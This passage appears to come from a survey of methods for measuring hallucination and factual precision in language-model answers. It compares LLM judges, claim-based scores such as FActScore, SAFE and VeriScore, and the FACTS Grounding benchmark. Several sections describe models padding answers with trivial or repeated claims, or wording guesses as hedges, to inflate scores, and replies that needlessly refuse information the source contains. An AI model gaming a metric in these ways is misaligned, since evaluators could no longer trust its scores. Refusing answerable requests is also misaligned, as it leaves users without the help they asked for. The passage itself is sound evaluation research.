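To measure the effect, Valjakka and colleagues took 300 questions from three collections: TriviaQA (trivia), HotpotQA (questions that need several facts) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). Three small open models each answered every question, giving 900 answers. One person labelled all the answers under the second rule, checking the reference first and searching elsewhere when that wasn't enough. A second person independently labelled 300 of them, and the two agreed on 271 (kappa = 0.808).

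Seven LLM judges then labelled the same answers under different prompts. One prompt defined a hallucination as any claim that the reference contradicts or doesn't support, and told the judge not to use outside knowledge. Another limited hallucinations to contradictions and specific falsehoods, and said that "absent from reference" is not the same as "contradicted by reference". The table shows agreement with the human labels on the 300 answers by Llama 3 8B, with the first prompt's result before the arrow. A false alarm is an answer only the judge flagged, and a miss is one only the human flagged.

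| Judge | Kappa | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.306 → 0.779 | 110 → 20 | 1 → 13 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.530 → 0.756 | 70 → 15 | 3 → 21 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.536 → 0.655 | 58 → 23 | 13 → 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.712 → 0.764 | 27 → 17 | 16 → 18 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.567 → 0.591 | 52 → 23 | 14 → 37 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.313 → 0.483 | 96 → 42 | 12 → 35 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.370 → 0.303 | 59 → 13 | 36 → 85 |

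The difference was even larger on answers by Mistral 7B. Under the first prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of the 147 answers that the human had passed. Its kappa was 0.021 under that prompt and 0.619 under the second.

Agreement was bound to improve somewhat, because the second prompt gives the judge the human's rule. The size of the improvement is more informative, as is the contrast between the two strongest judges. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed well with the human under either prompt, apparently because it accepted many true additions even when instructed to flag unsupported claims. GPT-5.4 seems to have followed that instruction more literally. If the human had labeled by the first prompt's rule, GPT-5.4 might have agreed with the human more often than Claude Opus 4.7 did.

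The second prompt differed in format as well as in its rule, since it was longer and included a decision tree. Valjakka and colleagues separated the two factors for GPT-5-mini by writing a short and a structured version of each rule. With the first rule, kappa over all 900 answers was 0.409 for the short version and 0.305 for the structured one. With the second rule, it was 0.714 and 0.739, respectively. The rule clearly mattered more than the format for this judge, but they didn't run the same test on the other six judges.

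Misses rose for every judge in the table. To tell a true addition from a false one, a judge needs knowledge that a short reference doesn't contain. The human could search for it, but the judges' prompts contained only the question, the reference and the answer.

### Strict entailment and true elaborations

An entailment model applied to the same answers produced almost nothing but false alarms. With a cut-off of 0.5, it wrongly flagged 468 answers, about 94% of those the human had passed, and missed 6 that it should have flagged. Its kappa was between 0.025 and 0.053.

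The strict rule may not be the only cause. The model received the reference as its source and the answer as the text to check. Some references are just a name, such as "Jimmy Carter". Without the question, a name doesn't entail even a correct sentence about which president supports Habitat for Humanity. Lowering the cut-off to 0.01 raised kappa to between 0.217 and 0.395, still well below the values for the better LLM judges.

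To test how much true additions cause false alarms, Valjakka and colleagues took 140 answers that both people had passed. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, cut each one down to its core answer without rewording what was left. For example, "The River Yarra flows through the city of Melbourne, which is the capital of the Australian state of Victoria" would lose its final clause. People who couldn't see the judge's labels checked the cuts and rejected two, leaving 138 pairs of original and shortened answers.

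The average answer length fell from 48 words to 16. GPT-5-mini, using the first prompt, flagged 52.9% of the full answers and 23.2% of the shortened ones. Forty-five answers went from flagged to passed, and four went from passed to flagged. True elaborations therefore explain more than half of these false alarms, but GPT-5-mini still flagged 32 of the shortened answers.

These results come from short references and answers of at most 128 tokens, so they may not carry over to long-form answers. Even within that range, the judges agreed with the human less often as answers got longer. The three best judges, using the second prompt, disagreed with the human on 4% to 5% of answers of up to 32 tokens and on 18% to 19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more.

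Longer answers could widen the gap between the two rules because they have more room for true additions. But they often come with long sources, which support more of the additions and so could narrow the gap.

### When the source is the only authority

Valjakka and colleagues accept that the stricter rule is often the right one for summaries and for systems that answer from retrieved documents. If a lawyer asks what a contract requires, a true statement about common practice is still a mistake when the answer presents it as a term of the contract. Likewise, a bridge authority that asks for a summary of its inspection file needs to know that the 4 million didn't come from the file, even if the figure later proves correct.

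Niu and colleagues give a practical reason for strictness. Models often make mistakes when they state detailed facts from memory, partly because their knowledge is out of date, so developers commonly tell them to use only the documents provided. Additions can also be hard to check. Bao and colleagues found that models summarizing short passages often added information that was difficult to confirm even with outside sources.

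TRUE argues that checking against the source is also a better-defined task. Raters can all read the same passage, but their judgments of what is true in the world depend on what each knows and believes.

Some business records in RAGTruth have an empty field for a service such as Wi-Fi, and some models treated this as a "no". A model might then state that a restaurant has no Wi-Fi when the record has no information about it. Niu and colleagues label these cases as baseless information and give them a separate tag.

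They also tag additions that may be true, such as the unsourced name of a local police officer. Evaluators can therefore use the same annotations whether they count these additions as errors, as for a contract or a medical record, or ignore them, as for a general assistant.

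## Scores built from individual claims

Most automatic measures of long answers split the answer into claims, check each one and combine the verdicts into a score. The score looks exact, but it depends on several earlier choices. Depending on how an evaluator splits its one sentence, answer C can score anywhere from 0 to 0.8. Most methods use some version of these steps:

1. **Extract the claims**, such as the three in answer E.
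2. **Make each claim understandable alone.** "It was closed because of corrosion" becomes "The Orrin Bridge was closed in 2019 because of corrosion". Researchers call this decontextualization.
3. **Drop some claims.** These include opinions and other statements that nobody can check, and sometimes irrelevant claims.
4. **Find evidence** in a supplied source, an encyclopedia or a web search.
5. **Judge each claim** against that evidence.
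6. **Combine the verdicts** into one number.

### FActScore

FActScore established this approach for biographies. It splits an answer into atomic facts, which are short sentences with one piece of information each, and calculates the answer's factual precision.

A model's score is the average over its answers, excluding refusals. Min and colleagues assume that whether the source supports a fact is never debatable, that all facts matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. They chose biographies as the task and Wikipedia as the source because these roughly meet the assumptions.

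In the human version, annotators revised facts drafted by InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. A second group labelled each fact as supported, not supported or irrelevant. The process cost about $4 per answer. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 71.5%.

According to the instructions, irrelevant facts should be removed from the biography without checking them. But the published scores match the supported share of all facts, including irrelevant ones. For PerplexityAI, the averages were 64.9% supported, 11.1% not supported and 14.8% irrelevant, with refusals making up the rest. Dividing 64.9 by the sum of these three percentages gives the published 71.5%. Leaving out the irrelevant facts would give about 85%.

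The automatic version uses InstructGPT to extract the facts and another model to check them against Wikipedia passages. Min and colleagues report an error below 2 percentage points, but no single checker stayed below 2 points for all three systems. A checker built on the open model LLaMA was off by 1.4 points for InstructGPT, 0.4 for ChatGPT and 9.9 for PerplexityAI. With ChatGPT as the checker, the errors were 5.1, 6.8 and 0.8 points, respectively.

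ChatGPT judged individual facts more accurately, but it mostly erred in one direction, by accepting unsupported facts. The LLaMA checker made more mistakes, but they largely cancelled out. An average score can therefore be accurate even when many individual verdicts are wrong.

FActScore doesn't measure what an answer leaves out. In one example, a biography of Mary I of England is accurate but never explains how she returned to the line of succession after being excluded from it. But by default, the software released by Min and colleagues lowers the score of answers with fewer than ten facts (roughly two sentences). All five bridge answers would lose points, including answer E, which covers both halves of the question. The penalty doesn't apply to answers with more than ten facts, so the Mary I biography might lose no points for its omission.

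### SAFE and F1@K

SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), from 2024, extended the approach to questions on many subjects by using Google Search for evidence. It also added a form of recall. Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *FaStfact*, give the formulas. S is the number of supported claims, N is the number of unsupported ones and K is the number of supported claims that a good answer should contain:

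Precision = S ÷ (S + N)

Recall at K = min(S ÷ K, 1)

F1@K combines the two in the same way as ordinary F1.

With K = 2 and no relevance filter, the bridge answers score as follows:

| Answer | S | N | Precision | Recall | F1@2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B, against the source | 1 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| B, against the world | 3 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
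| C | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| D, if it has no checkable claim | 0 | 0 | Undefined | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| D, if its sentence counts as supported | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| E | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Recall at K again gives answer A a perfect score. Answer D can score higher than answer C, even though C at least gives the correct reason for the closure.

The choice of K also matters. In the LongFact results that Bang and colleagues summarize, GPT-4 Turbo scores 95.0 when K is 64 and 66.4 when K is 178. Wan and colleagues object that evaluators often set K to the median or maximum number of claims that the pipeline extracts from a sample of answers. K then depends on the extractor and on which models happen to be in the sample. They also point out that adding true but trivial claims never lowers the score. (Generic answers raise the same problem.)

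### What a relevance filter changes

SAFE checks whether each claim is relevant to the topic of the question. Both claims in answer A are about the Orrin Bridge, so they would probably pass. The extraction prompt in *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), a study of medical answers, is stricter and marks a claim as relevant only if it helps to answer the question. Answer A would lose both claims under that test.

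Suppose that both filters remove the chemistry from answer B, and that only the stricter one removes the repair cost from answer E, since the user didn't ask about it:

| Answer | No filter | Relevant to the topic | Helps to answer the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| B, against the source | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| B, against the world | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| E | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

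For answer B, either filter removes the difference between the two kinds of evidence, because the source and the world agree about the one claim that remains. The stricter filter also corrects answer A's score, but it raises answer E to a perfect score by discarding its only unsupported claim. An evaluator could avoid this by using every claim to calculate precision and only the relevant ones to calculate recall. Answer A would then score 0, and answer E would stay at 0.80.

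Filters can also remove relevant claims by mistake. Wan and colleagues examined SAFE's output for an answer about the difference between *a priori* knowledge, which doesn't depend on experience, and *a posteriori* knowledge, which does. The relevance check had removed the claim that defined *a priori* knowledge.

### VeriScore and checkable claims

FActScore and SAFE are designed to split everything in a sentence into claims, so they can produce unverifiable ones such as "The implications are significant". *VERISCORE* (2024) extracts only verifiable claims, which describe an event or state with enough detail to check it, such as a time or place. It leaves out opinions, advice and hypotheticals.

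Three annotators compared the claims that VeriScore and SAFE extracted from 120 text samples. They preferred SAFE's claims in only 26 of 360 judgments and were hesitant in 19 of those. This supports VeriScore's extraction method but doesn't test whether its final score is accurate.

Extractors may treat a vague answer differently. "Bridges are sometimes closed to keep people safe" is a general truth, but it names no particular bridge, date or danger. One extractor might keep it and another might not, so answer D could score either 0.67 or 0. *WildClaims* (2025) found that results also depended on the extractor in real conversations with ChatGPT. Annotators considered 40% of the claims from one automatic extractor worth checking, compared with 64% from another.

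### How splitting changes the score

Precision divides by the number of claims, so the way a method splits a sentence can change the score even if every verdict is correct. Answers C and E can be divided in at least four reasonable ways. In the table, each score is F1@2 against the source, followed by the numbers of supported and unsupported claims:

| Method of splitting | Answer C | Answer E |
|---|---|---|
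| Whole sentence | 0.00 (0, 1) | 0.00 (0, 1) |
| Closure with its details, cost separate | 0.00 (0, 1) | 0.50 (1, 1) |
| Reason, duration and cost | 0.50 (1, 1) | 0.80 (2, 1) |
| Closure itself, reason, each time detail and cost | 0.80 (2, 1) | 0.89 (4, 1) |

Under the finest split, answer C gets credit for saying that the bridge closed, which the user already knew. That extra claim gives it the same score as answer E gets under the third method. K would also have to change with the method, because two facts contain less information when each fact is smaller.

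The number of claims varies just as widely in practice. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) compared extractors on six sets of texts, from single sentences to whole answers. A prompt based on FActScore produced an average of 22.9 claims per text, one based on VeriScore produced 8.3, and DyDecomp, a system trained to decide when to split, produced 1.7.

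They then counted a text as supported only if all its claims were supported. This rule penalizes splitting a text into many claims. If a checker correctly accepts 98% of true claims, and its errors are independent, it will accept an entirely true text 85% of the time with 8 claims and 63% with 23. The FActScore prompt reached an F1 of 65.5%, averaged over supported and unsupported texts, and the VeriScore prompt reached 69.8%. Magomere and colleagues' own extractor produced 8.1 claims per text and reached 71.8%. DyDecomp scored about as low as the FActScore prompt, but it used different models, so splitting too little may not be the only reason for its low score.

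Lage and Ostermann (2025) show in *OpenFActScore* how much a published score can change with the software used to calculate it. They recalculated FActScore for ten models using two open models, Olmo to extract the facts and Gemma to check them. GPT-4 scored 50.1%, compared with 73.1% and 59.9% under the two original versions.

The new scores correlate with both sets of old ones at more than 0.99. Lage and Ostermann report that the ranking stays the same, but the top two models switch places in one of the old sets, where ChatGPT leads GPT-4 by half a point. GPT-4 leads in the other old set and in the new scores.

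The new extractor may explain much of the fall. When Gemma checked facts that people had revised, it gave ChatGPT 60.0%, close to the human score of 58.3%. ChatGPT scored only 46.5% when Olmo extracted the facts, from biographies of different people. Those people don't seem to have been harder to write about, because both original versions of FActScore had given ChatGPT slightly higher scores on them. FActScores from different software are therefore not comparable, even when each program ranks models sensibly.

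### Keeping the context

A claim extracted from an answer can lose the information needed to check it. One way to measure this, used in *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026), is to look for names and dates that went missing during extraction. This method needs a separate check for unclear pronouns. In the paper's example, an extractor splits a sentence about Albert Einstein into one claim that names him and another that begins "He received the Nobel Prize". The claims get a full score because Einstein's name appears somewhere in the set, even though the second claim doesn't say who won the prize.

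Adding context can also introduce errors if the extractor guesses wrongly. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) proposes Claimify, a method that extracts a claim only when there is high confidence in how to interpret the text. This avoids wrong guesses but leaves ambiguous statements unchecked. DnDScore, also from 2025, splits the text first and then adds only the context needed to identify the people and things in each claim.

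*When Rubrics Fail* uses a prompt that rewrites medical statements about a particular patient as general claims, so that a checker can compare them with published sources. But a treatment that is right in general may be wrong for that patient, and checking the general claim wouldn't catch the error.

Keeping all the context makes claims longer, and one wrong detail then sinks the whole claim. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), in *TriQua*, try to avoid this by storing a simple core statement with its details attached. In their example, the core is that France has a population of 64.5 million, and the details are that the figure is for 2026 and excludes the overseas departments. The checker sees everything together but marks the core and each detail separately. The score is:

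TriQuaScore = supported cores and details ÷ all cores and details, counting repeats once

In answer C, the core is that the bridge closed, and the details are corrosion and three months. The method would probably mark two of these three claims as supported, giving a score of 0.67.

Counting repeats once matters because several claims may need the same detail. For example, a sentence about the footballer Ronaldo winning two trophies with Corinthians becomes two claims that both mention the club. Counting the club twice would put four items in the denominator, although the sentence contains only three pieces of information.

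Liu, Thoma and Rettinger compared the scores with human scores for 157 of the ChatGPT biographies from FActScore, running the method with five different models. TriQua's average error per biography was 7.9 to 8.5 percentage points, compared with 8.7 to 9.0 for VeriScore. When TriQua marked each core and its details as a single unit, its error rose to 9.2 to 10.1 points, so partial credit reduces the error by a point or two. The human scores also count small facts, so the comparison favours methods that do the same.

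### FaStfact's test against human labels

Wan and colleagues collected 400 long answers from five existing benchmarks and had people label both the claims and the verdicts. The answers average 465 words. The table combines their scores with claim counts from Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ElementCheck*, who used 380 of the same answers:

| Method | Claims per answer | Average score |
|---|---|---|
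| People | About 18 | 0.792 |
| FaStfact | 17 | 0.780 |
| VeriScore | 34 | 0.899 |
| SAFE | 94 | 0.960 |

SAFE extracted about five times as many claims as people did and gave much higher scores. Many of its claims are probably repeats or trivial. In the answer about *a priori* knowledge, Wan and colleagues judged SAFE's extraction to be wrong in 39 of 57 cases. It produced "A posteriori knowledge relies on empirical evidence" and then the same sentence with "for justification" added. It also produced a garbled claim that a truth is necessarily true. But elsewhere they report that SAFE's count differs from the human count by only about 14 claims per answer. One study may have counted claims before SAFE's filter and the other after it.

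VeriScore extracted fewer unnecessary claims but also missed some it should have included. An LLM judge estimated that the missed claims equaled 10% to 19% of the number VeriScore extracted, depending on which model wrote the answers.

FaStfact extracts claims from long passages instead of single sentences, which makes repeated claims easier to notice. The same model that extracts a claim also predicts whether it is true. If the model gives a definite verdict with a high enough probability, FaStfact accepts the verdict and skips the search. This reduces token use to about 5,600 per answer, compared with 22,800 for VeriScore and 49,600 for SAFE. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) saves time by using one model trained to extract and check all the claims in a single step. The paper reports that earlier methods can take more than 100 seconds per answer.

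FaStfact's average score differs from the human average by only 0.012, partly because its errors cancel out. It gave biographies 0.677 where people gave 0.522, and it gave the longest answers 0.774 where people gave 0.889. Across the five sources, the gap for each source averaged about 0.07. The annotators also appear to have started from FaStfact's claims, since the results list how many claims people removed, added or revised. Starting there would bring the human labels closer to FaStfact's than to the other methods'.

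These scores use a new formula for recall, which Wan and colleagues designed to penalize answers with too many claims as well as those with too few:

Recall = 2 ÷ (1 + e^(γ × |S − K′|))

Here γ sets the size of the penalty, and K′ is the number of claims that people think an extractor should find in that answer. Answer A contains two claims, so K′ is 2 and Answer A gets full marks again. If a model pads an answer with twenty true but useless claims, K′ also rises by about twenty and the score stays the same. The formula does penalize a method that extracts the same claim several times. It measures the quality of the extraction better than the completeness of the answer.

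### Checking sentences instead

ElementCheck checks most sentences without splitting them. A language model first maps which people, things and dates in a sentence are linked. If the links form one compact group, ElementCheck checks the whole sentence. If they form separate groups or a long chain, it checks each link individually. It then turns any links it couldn't confirm or refute into a new claim and searches again.

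To test this, Wang and colleagues matched the human-labelled claims to 5,020 sentences. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of supported and unsupported sentences that a method labels correctly. All methods ran on GPT-4o mini. On 2,468 sentences that ElementCheck, VeriScore and FaStfact all covered, the results were:

| Method | Supported or not | Supported, refuted or not enough evidence |
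|---|---|---|
| ElementCheck | 73.8% | 57.1% |
| VeriScore | 74.4% | 51.8% |
| FaStfact | 65.1% | 48.0% |

ElementCheck recognized supported statements about as well as VeriScore and was better at separating false statements from unconfirmed ones. SAFE isn't in this comparison, but its balanced accuracy in the main tests was only 53% to 59% on the same benchmark's five sources. The rules for combining verdicts may have hurt the claim-based methods, since one unsupported claim failed the whole sentence.

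Adding the second search to ElementCheck raised the share of unsupported sentences it caught from 16% to 52%, while the share of supported sentences it accepted fell from 95% to 89%. Overall accuracy, which was 79% without the second search, rose by less than 3 points. When most sentences are supported, a checker that accepts almost everything can have high overall accuracy and still inflate the scores of the models it evaluates.

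Liu, Thoma and Rettinger also found that splitting can hurt. They tested short but complex claims with the evidence supplied. A large Qwen model reached an F1 of 86.2% when it judged each claim whole and 85.9% when it used TriQua. A smaller Qwen model scored 87.6% and 83.5%. But Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, found that single claims generally gave better results than whole sentences when checking without outside evidence. They ask a model the same question several times and measure how consistently its answers support each part of the first one.

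### Evidence and missed errors

The evidence can limit a score's accuracy as much as the way the answer is split into claims. Many methods give the checker only the short descriptions shown in search results, which average 24 words. FaStfact, a method from Wan and colleagues, instead retrieves the full pages and selects the relevant passages. In their example, an answer claims that the smartphone market grew by 27% a year from 2010 to 2015. VeriScore could not settle the claim from the short descriptions. FaStfact refuted it using sales figures that imply average growth of about 37% a year.

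Better evidence wouldn't change the score in this case, because both verdicts count as unsupported. More text can also make the checker less accurate. With the second search on, ElementCheck's balanced accuracy was 70.5% when it used ten short descriptions and 65.6% when it used passages from full pages.

*FactAlign* (2024) replaced Google with Wikipedia in SAFE. The number of supported claims per answer correlated with the original version's count at 0.93, and the number of unsupported claims at 0.82. The lower correlation for unsupported claims is a concern for anyone using SAFE to find errors, although even a high correlation wouldn't show that the labels were right.

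*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) looked for errors that its automatic checker had missed. Experts reviewed 100 claims that the checker had accepted, without seeing its verdicts, and found that five were wrong. In two answers, for example, a heart-rate threshold was 175 beats per minute instead of 170. After adjusting for how they chose the claims, the researchers estimate that 3.2% of all accepted claims are wrong, with a range of 0.7% to 6.7%.

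A second LLM judge helped locate claims that the checker had wrongly accepted. Among accepted claims, experts rejected 27.3% of those the second judge disputed, compared with 2.2% of a random sample. But the experts saw only accepted claims, so the results don't show how often the checker rejected correct ones.

### What an answer leaves out

Precision and recall at K can rank models differently. In the LongFact results, Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8%, but its F1@64 was only 73.5, far below GPT-4 Turbo's 95.0. Those figures imply that Claude 3 Haiku's answers averaged roughly 39 supported claims, well short of the 64 needed for full recall.

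The FActScore results contain a similar case. Alpaca 65B, an open model from 2023, averaged 17.1 facts per biography with 55.6% precision. Vicuna 13B averaged 50.9 facts with 46.6% precision, so it was less accurate but produced about 24 supported facts per biography to Alpaca's 10. Which model ranks higher on F1@K depends on the evaluator's choice of K. When F1@K is applied to these averages, Alpaca leads by 0.70 to 0.64 if K is 10, and Vicuna leads by 0.59 to 0.40 if K is 30.

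These comparisons measure how much a model writes, not whether it includes what the user needs. To check for that content, an evaluator has to list the required facts, such as the reason and duration that the bridge query asks for. FactRBench, a benchmark introduced in *VeriFact* (2025), measures recall against reference facts from language models and people. ICAT (2025) assesses the accuracy and coverage of long answers by splitting them into claims and searching for evidence.

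Someone still has to choose the reference list. A short list may suit the bridge question, but experts could disagree about what a biography of Mary I must include. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger leave recall out of TriQua because they consider both reference lists and values of K too subjective.

Coverage also depends on extraction. *VeriFact* tries to recover facts that a method misses or leaves incomplete when it processes sentences separately. To test this, four annotators corrected and completed a set of 1,168 facts, with two working on each fact. The researchers chose answers because SAFE's extraction often failed on them, so the set can't show how common such failures are.

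This could affect recall, as in answer B. The sentence "Inspectors found corrosion in the cables" explains the closure only because it answers a question about why the bridge closed. An extractor that reads the sentence alone will produce a true claim about corrosion but none about the reason for the closure. A strict comparison with the list would then lower answer B's recall from 0.50 to 0.

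## Generic and evasive answers

Checking claims works badly when an answer makes hardly any. Answer D, "Bridges are sometimes closed to keep people safe", gives no cause or date that a checker could mark wrong. Its precision against the world is undefined if the extractor finds no claims in it, or perfect if the extractor counts the sentence as a claim. F1@K doesn't solve the problem, because a model can reach the required number of claims by adding trivial ones.

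A reply to the bridge question can avoid false statements about the closure in several ways:

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Bland truth | Bridges are sometimes closed to keep people safe. |
| Hedge | It may have closed for maintenance, possibly for some months. |
| Admission of ignorance | I don't know why it closed or for how long. |
| Refusal | I can't answer questions about bridge closures. |
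| Padding | The Orrin Bridge is a bridge. It is a structure. It closed for a time. |

### Which of these should lose points?

BEGIN has a separate generic label because Dziri and colleagues consider admitting ignorance better than inventing an answer. But a model that answers every question with "I don't know" never makes a factual error, so a metric that counts only errors would rank it first.

Whether "I don't know" is a fault depends on the source. If the user asked what the repair cost, it would be the right reply, because the source gives no figure. But the source does give the reason for the closure and its dates, so the same reply to the original query withholds information the model had. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a test of LLM judges, uses the label "fabricated answer" for a reply that invents something the source doesn't contain, and "unnecessary refusal" for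 one that withholds something it does contain. One of the judge prompts from Valjakka and colleagues similarly counts any confident, specific claim as a hallucination if the reference answer is "unknown".

A true but generic statement should be tolerated less than an admission of ignorance, because it looks like an answer and doesn't show that the model lacks the information. Hedges are harder to judge. "Probably corrosion, but I'm not sure about the dates" is useful, while "It may have closed for maintenance" could be a guess worded so that it can't be marked wrong. A checker that skips every statement containing "may" would miss such a guess, but one that ignores the word would penalize honest uncertainty.

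### One reply, many labels

Published schemes have no common name for these replies. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, test whether long answers stay within a supplied document. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, update that benchmark and add others, including a set of short factual questions called FACTS Parametric. Two of the bridge replies would probably get these labels:

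| Scheme | "I don't know" | Answer D |
|---|---|---|
| BEGIN | Generic | Generic |
| ANAH | No fact | Unverifiable |
| FACTS Grounding | Ineligible | Ineligible |
| FACTS Parametric | Not attempted | Not attempted |
| Valjakka and colleagues | Not a hallucination | Not a hallucination |
| RankJudge | Unnecessary refusal | Evasion |

Valjakka and colleagues treat unhelpfulness as separate from hallucination. Under their instructions, "I am not sure" does not count as a hallucination, even as an answer to "What is the capital of France?"

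Whether a metric counts admissions of ignorance as errors can change its result considerably. Suppose a model gives 60 correct answers, 20 false ones and 20 admissions of ignorance. Under Valjakka and colleagues' rule, its hallucination rate is 20%. Under FACTS Grounding, 40% of its answers count as inaccurate if the judges disqualify all the admissions.

### Rating specificity

One remedy is to ask people directly whether a reply is vague. For LaMDA, a Google dialogue system from 2022, raters judged whether each reply was specific to its context or would fit many other contexts. They would rate Answer D as not specific.

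The other four bridge answers would probably pass, including answer A, which ignores the question, and answer C, which gets the duration wrong. The invented repair cost even makes answer E look more specific. A specificity rating therefore needs a separate check for truth, or invented details will raise the score.

### Disqualifying answers that don't address the request

FACTS Grounding contains 1,719 prompts. Each has a document, a request that calls for a long answer and an instruction to use only that document. The documents average about 2,500 tokens, and the longest have 32,000. In the first version, three LLM judges (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) assess each answer in two stages:

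1. **Eligibility:** Each judge lists the instructions in the request, ranks them by importance and checks the answer against them, with a baseline answer for comparison. It then reports no issues, minor issues or major issues. An answer is ineligible only if all three judges find major issues.
2. **Grounding:** Each judge decides whether the document supports everything in the answer that needs support. One unsupported claim makes the whole answer inaccurate.

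The score is the share of answers that pass both stages, averaged over the judges. Google DeepMind (2024) and Jacovi and colleagues check eligibility first, while Cheng and colleagues describe checking grounding first. The order doesn't affect the score, because an answer has to pass both.

In one example, a user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter. The answer is that the company faced challenges that affected its revenue. The document supports this, but the answer contains no reasons, so it is ineligible.

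If the judges applied the rules strictly, none of the five bridge answers would pass. Answers A and D don't address the request, and answers B, C and E each contain something the source doesn't support. But if even one judge found only minor issues with answer A, it would count as accurate.

Disqualification lowered scores only slightly:

| Model | Grounding only | After disqualification |
|---|---|---|
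| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 85.8% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental | 85.6% | 83.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.2% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4o | 79.8% | 78.8% |
| o1-preview | 62.1% | 61.7% |

Disqualifying ineligible answers made the top two models swap places. Jacovi and colleagues describe the reduction in scores as 1% to 5%, but the averages for their nine models fell by 0.4 to 2.9 points. The share of ineligible answers may have been larger than the drop in scores, since disqualifying an answer that had already failed on grounding doesn't change the score.

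The judges also seem to have missed most ineligible answers. Jacovi and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with human labels on 450 answers. If "positive" in the results means ineligible, as the small number of disqualifications suggests, Claude caught 37% of the ineligible answers, Gemini 26% and GPT-4o 19%. Because all three had to agree, the combined test could have caught at most 19%. Jacovi and colleagues chose this rule to remove only the worst answers and keep the focus on grounding.

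The eligibility judges saw the request but not the document, because they agreed better with people that way. Without the document, a judge can spot an answer that gives no reasons, but can't tell whether an answer that gives two has left out a third.

The second version, from December 2025, keeps the same prompts but has Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 judge the responses using a revised grounding prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9%), GPT-5 (69.6%) and Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%). OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2%. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

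The lower scores don't mean that models got worse, because the grading also became stricter. On a set of 320 answers, GPT-5 with the old prompt accepted 93% of those that people considered grounded, but only 73% with the new prompt. The published scores also combine the two kinds of failure, so they don't show how much of o3's low score came from vague answers.

Another benchmark in the suite, FACTS Multimodal, tests completeness more concretely. People list the essential facts for each question about an image, and a response has to cover them without contradicting anything. GPT-5 would rank above Gemini 2.5 Pro on errors alone, because it avoided contradictions in 64.7% of responses against Gemini's 58.8%. But Gemini covered the essential facts more often, in 67.7% of responses against 59.9%, and had the higher combined score, 46.9% against 44.1%.

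### Removing trivial and repeated claims

Padding can survive an eligibility test if the answer also contains something useful. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, deal with it at the level of claims. Core can be added to FActScore, SAFE and similar methods, between extracting the claims and checking them:

1. Write down facts that are obviously true of any subject of that type. For people, these might be that the person exists, breathes and is famous.
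2. Give each claim in the answer a weight for how surprising it would be to someone who knew only those facts.
3. Drop claims that the obvious facts already imply.
4. From the rest, choose the set with the highest total weight in which no claim follows from another.
5. Check the chosen claims and calculate precision as usual.

The weight is:

Weight = −log P(claim given the obvious facts)

A trained classifier estimates the probability that each claim is true. A claim that is certain to be true has a weight of 0, and less likely claims weigh more. Core also requires a minimum share of the chosen claims to follow from the sentences they came from, which guards against extraction errors.

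Suppose a model pads answer C with three trivial sentences. The probabilities below are invented, and the weights use natural logarithms:

| Claim | Probability | Weight | Verdict | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is a bridge | 1.00 | 0.0 | Supported | No, obvious |
| It is a structure | 1.00 | 0.0 | Supported | No, obvious |
| It closed for a time | 0.50 | 0.7 | Supported | No, follows from the next claim |
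| It closed for three months | 0.02 | 3.9 | Contradicted | Yes |
| Corrosion led to the closure | 0.05 | 3.0 | Supported | Yes |

Without Core, the padding raises answer C's precision from 0.50 to 4/5, or 0.80. With Core, it stays at 1/2.

The weights also stop a model from earning partial credit by naming every possibility. If an answer states that a coin landed both heads and tails, a method that splits the statement in two will mark one half correct and score the answer 50%. Core keeps the combined claim, which is false, so the answer scores 0.

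To test the method, Jiang and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and the much older and smaller GPT-2 to write biographies full of trivial facts or repetition. These are the precision scores, with Mistral's normal biographies for comparison:

| Text | FActScore | FActScore with Core | SAFE | SAFE with Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, normal | 54.0% | 49.6% | 61.7% | 61.3% |
| Mistral, trivial | 83.0% | 36.2% | 84.8% | 29.6% |
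| Mistral, repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% | 80.6% | 14.5% |
| GPT-2, trivial | 82.2% | 0.7% | 70.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4% | 5.4% | 36.0% | 4.4% |

Without Core, GPT-2 scored 28 points higher on FActScore than Mistral's normal biographies just by writing trivial statements. It scored lower with repetition, perhaps because a model has to know at least one fact about a person to repeat it.

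Padding can also hide errors. In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues falsified about half of the supported claims in normal biographies and then added trivial or repetitive sentences. With enough padding, the falsified versions got higher FActScores than the originals, but they never did when Core was used.

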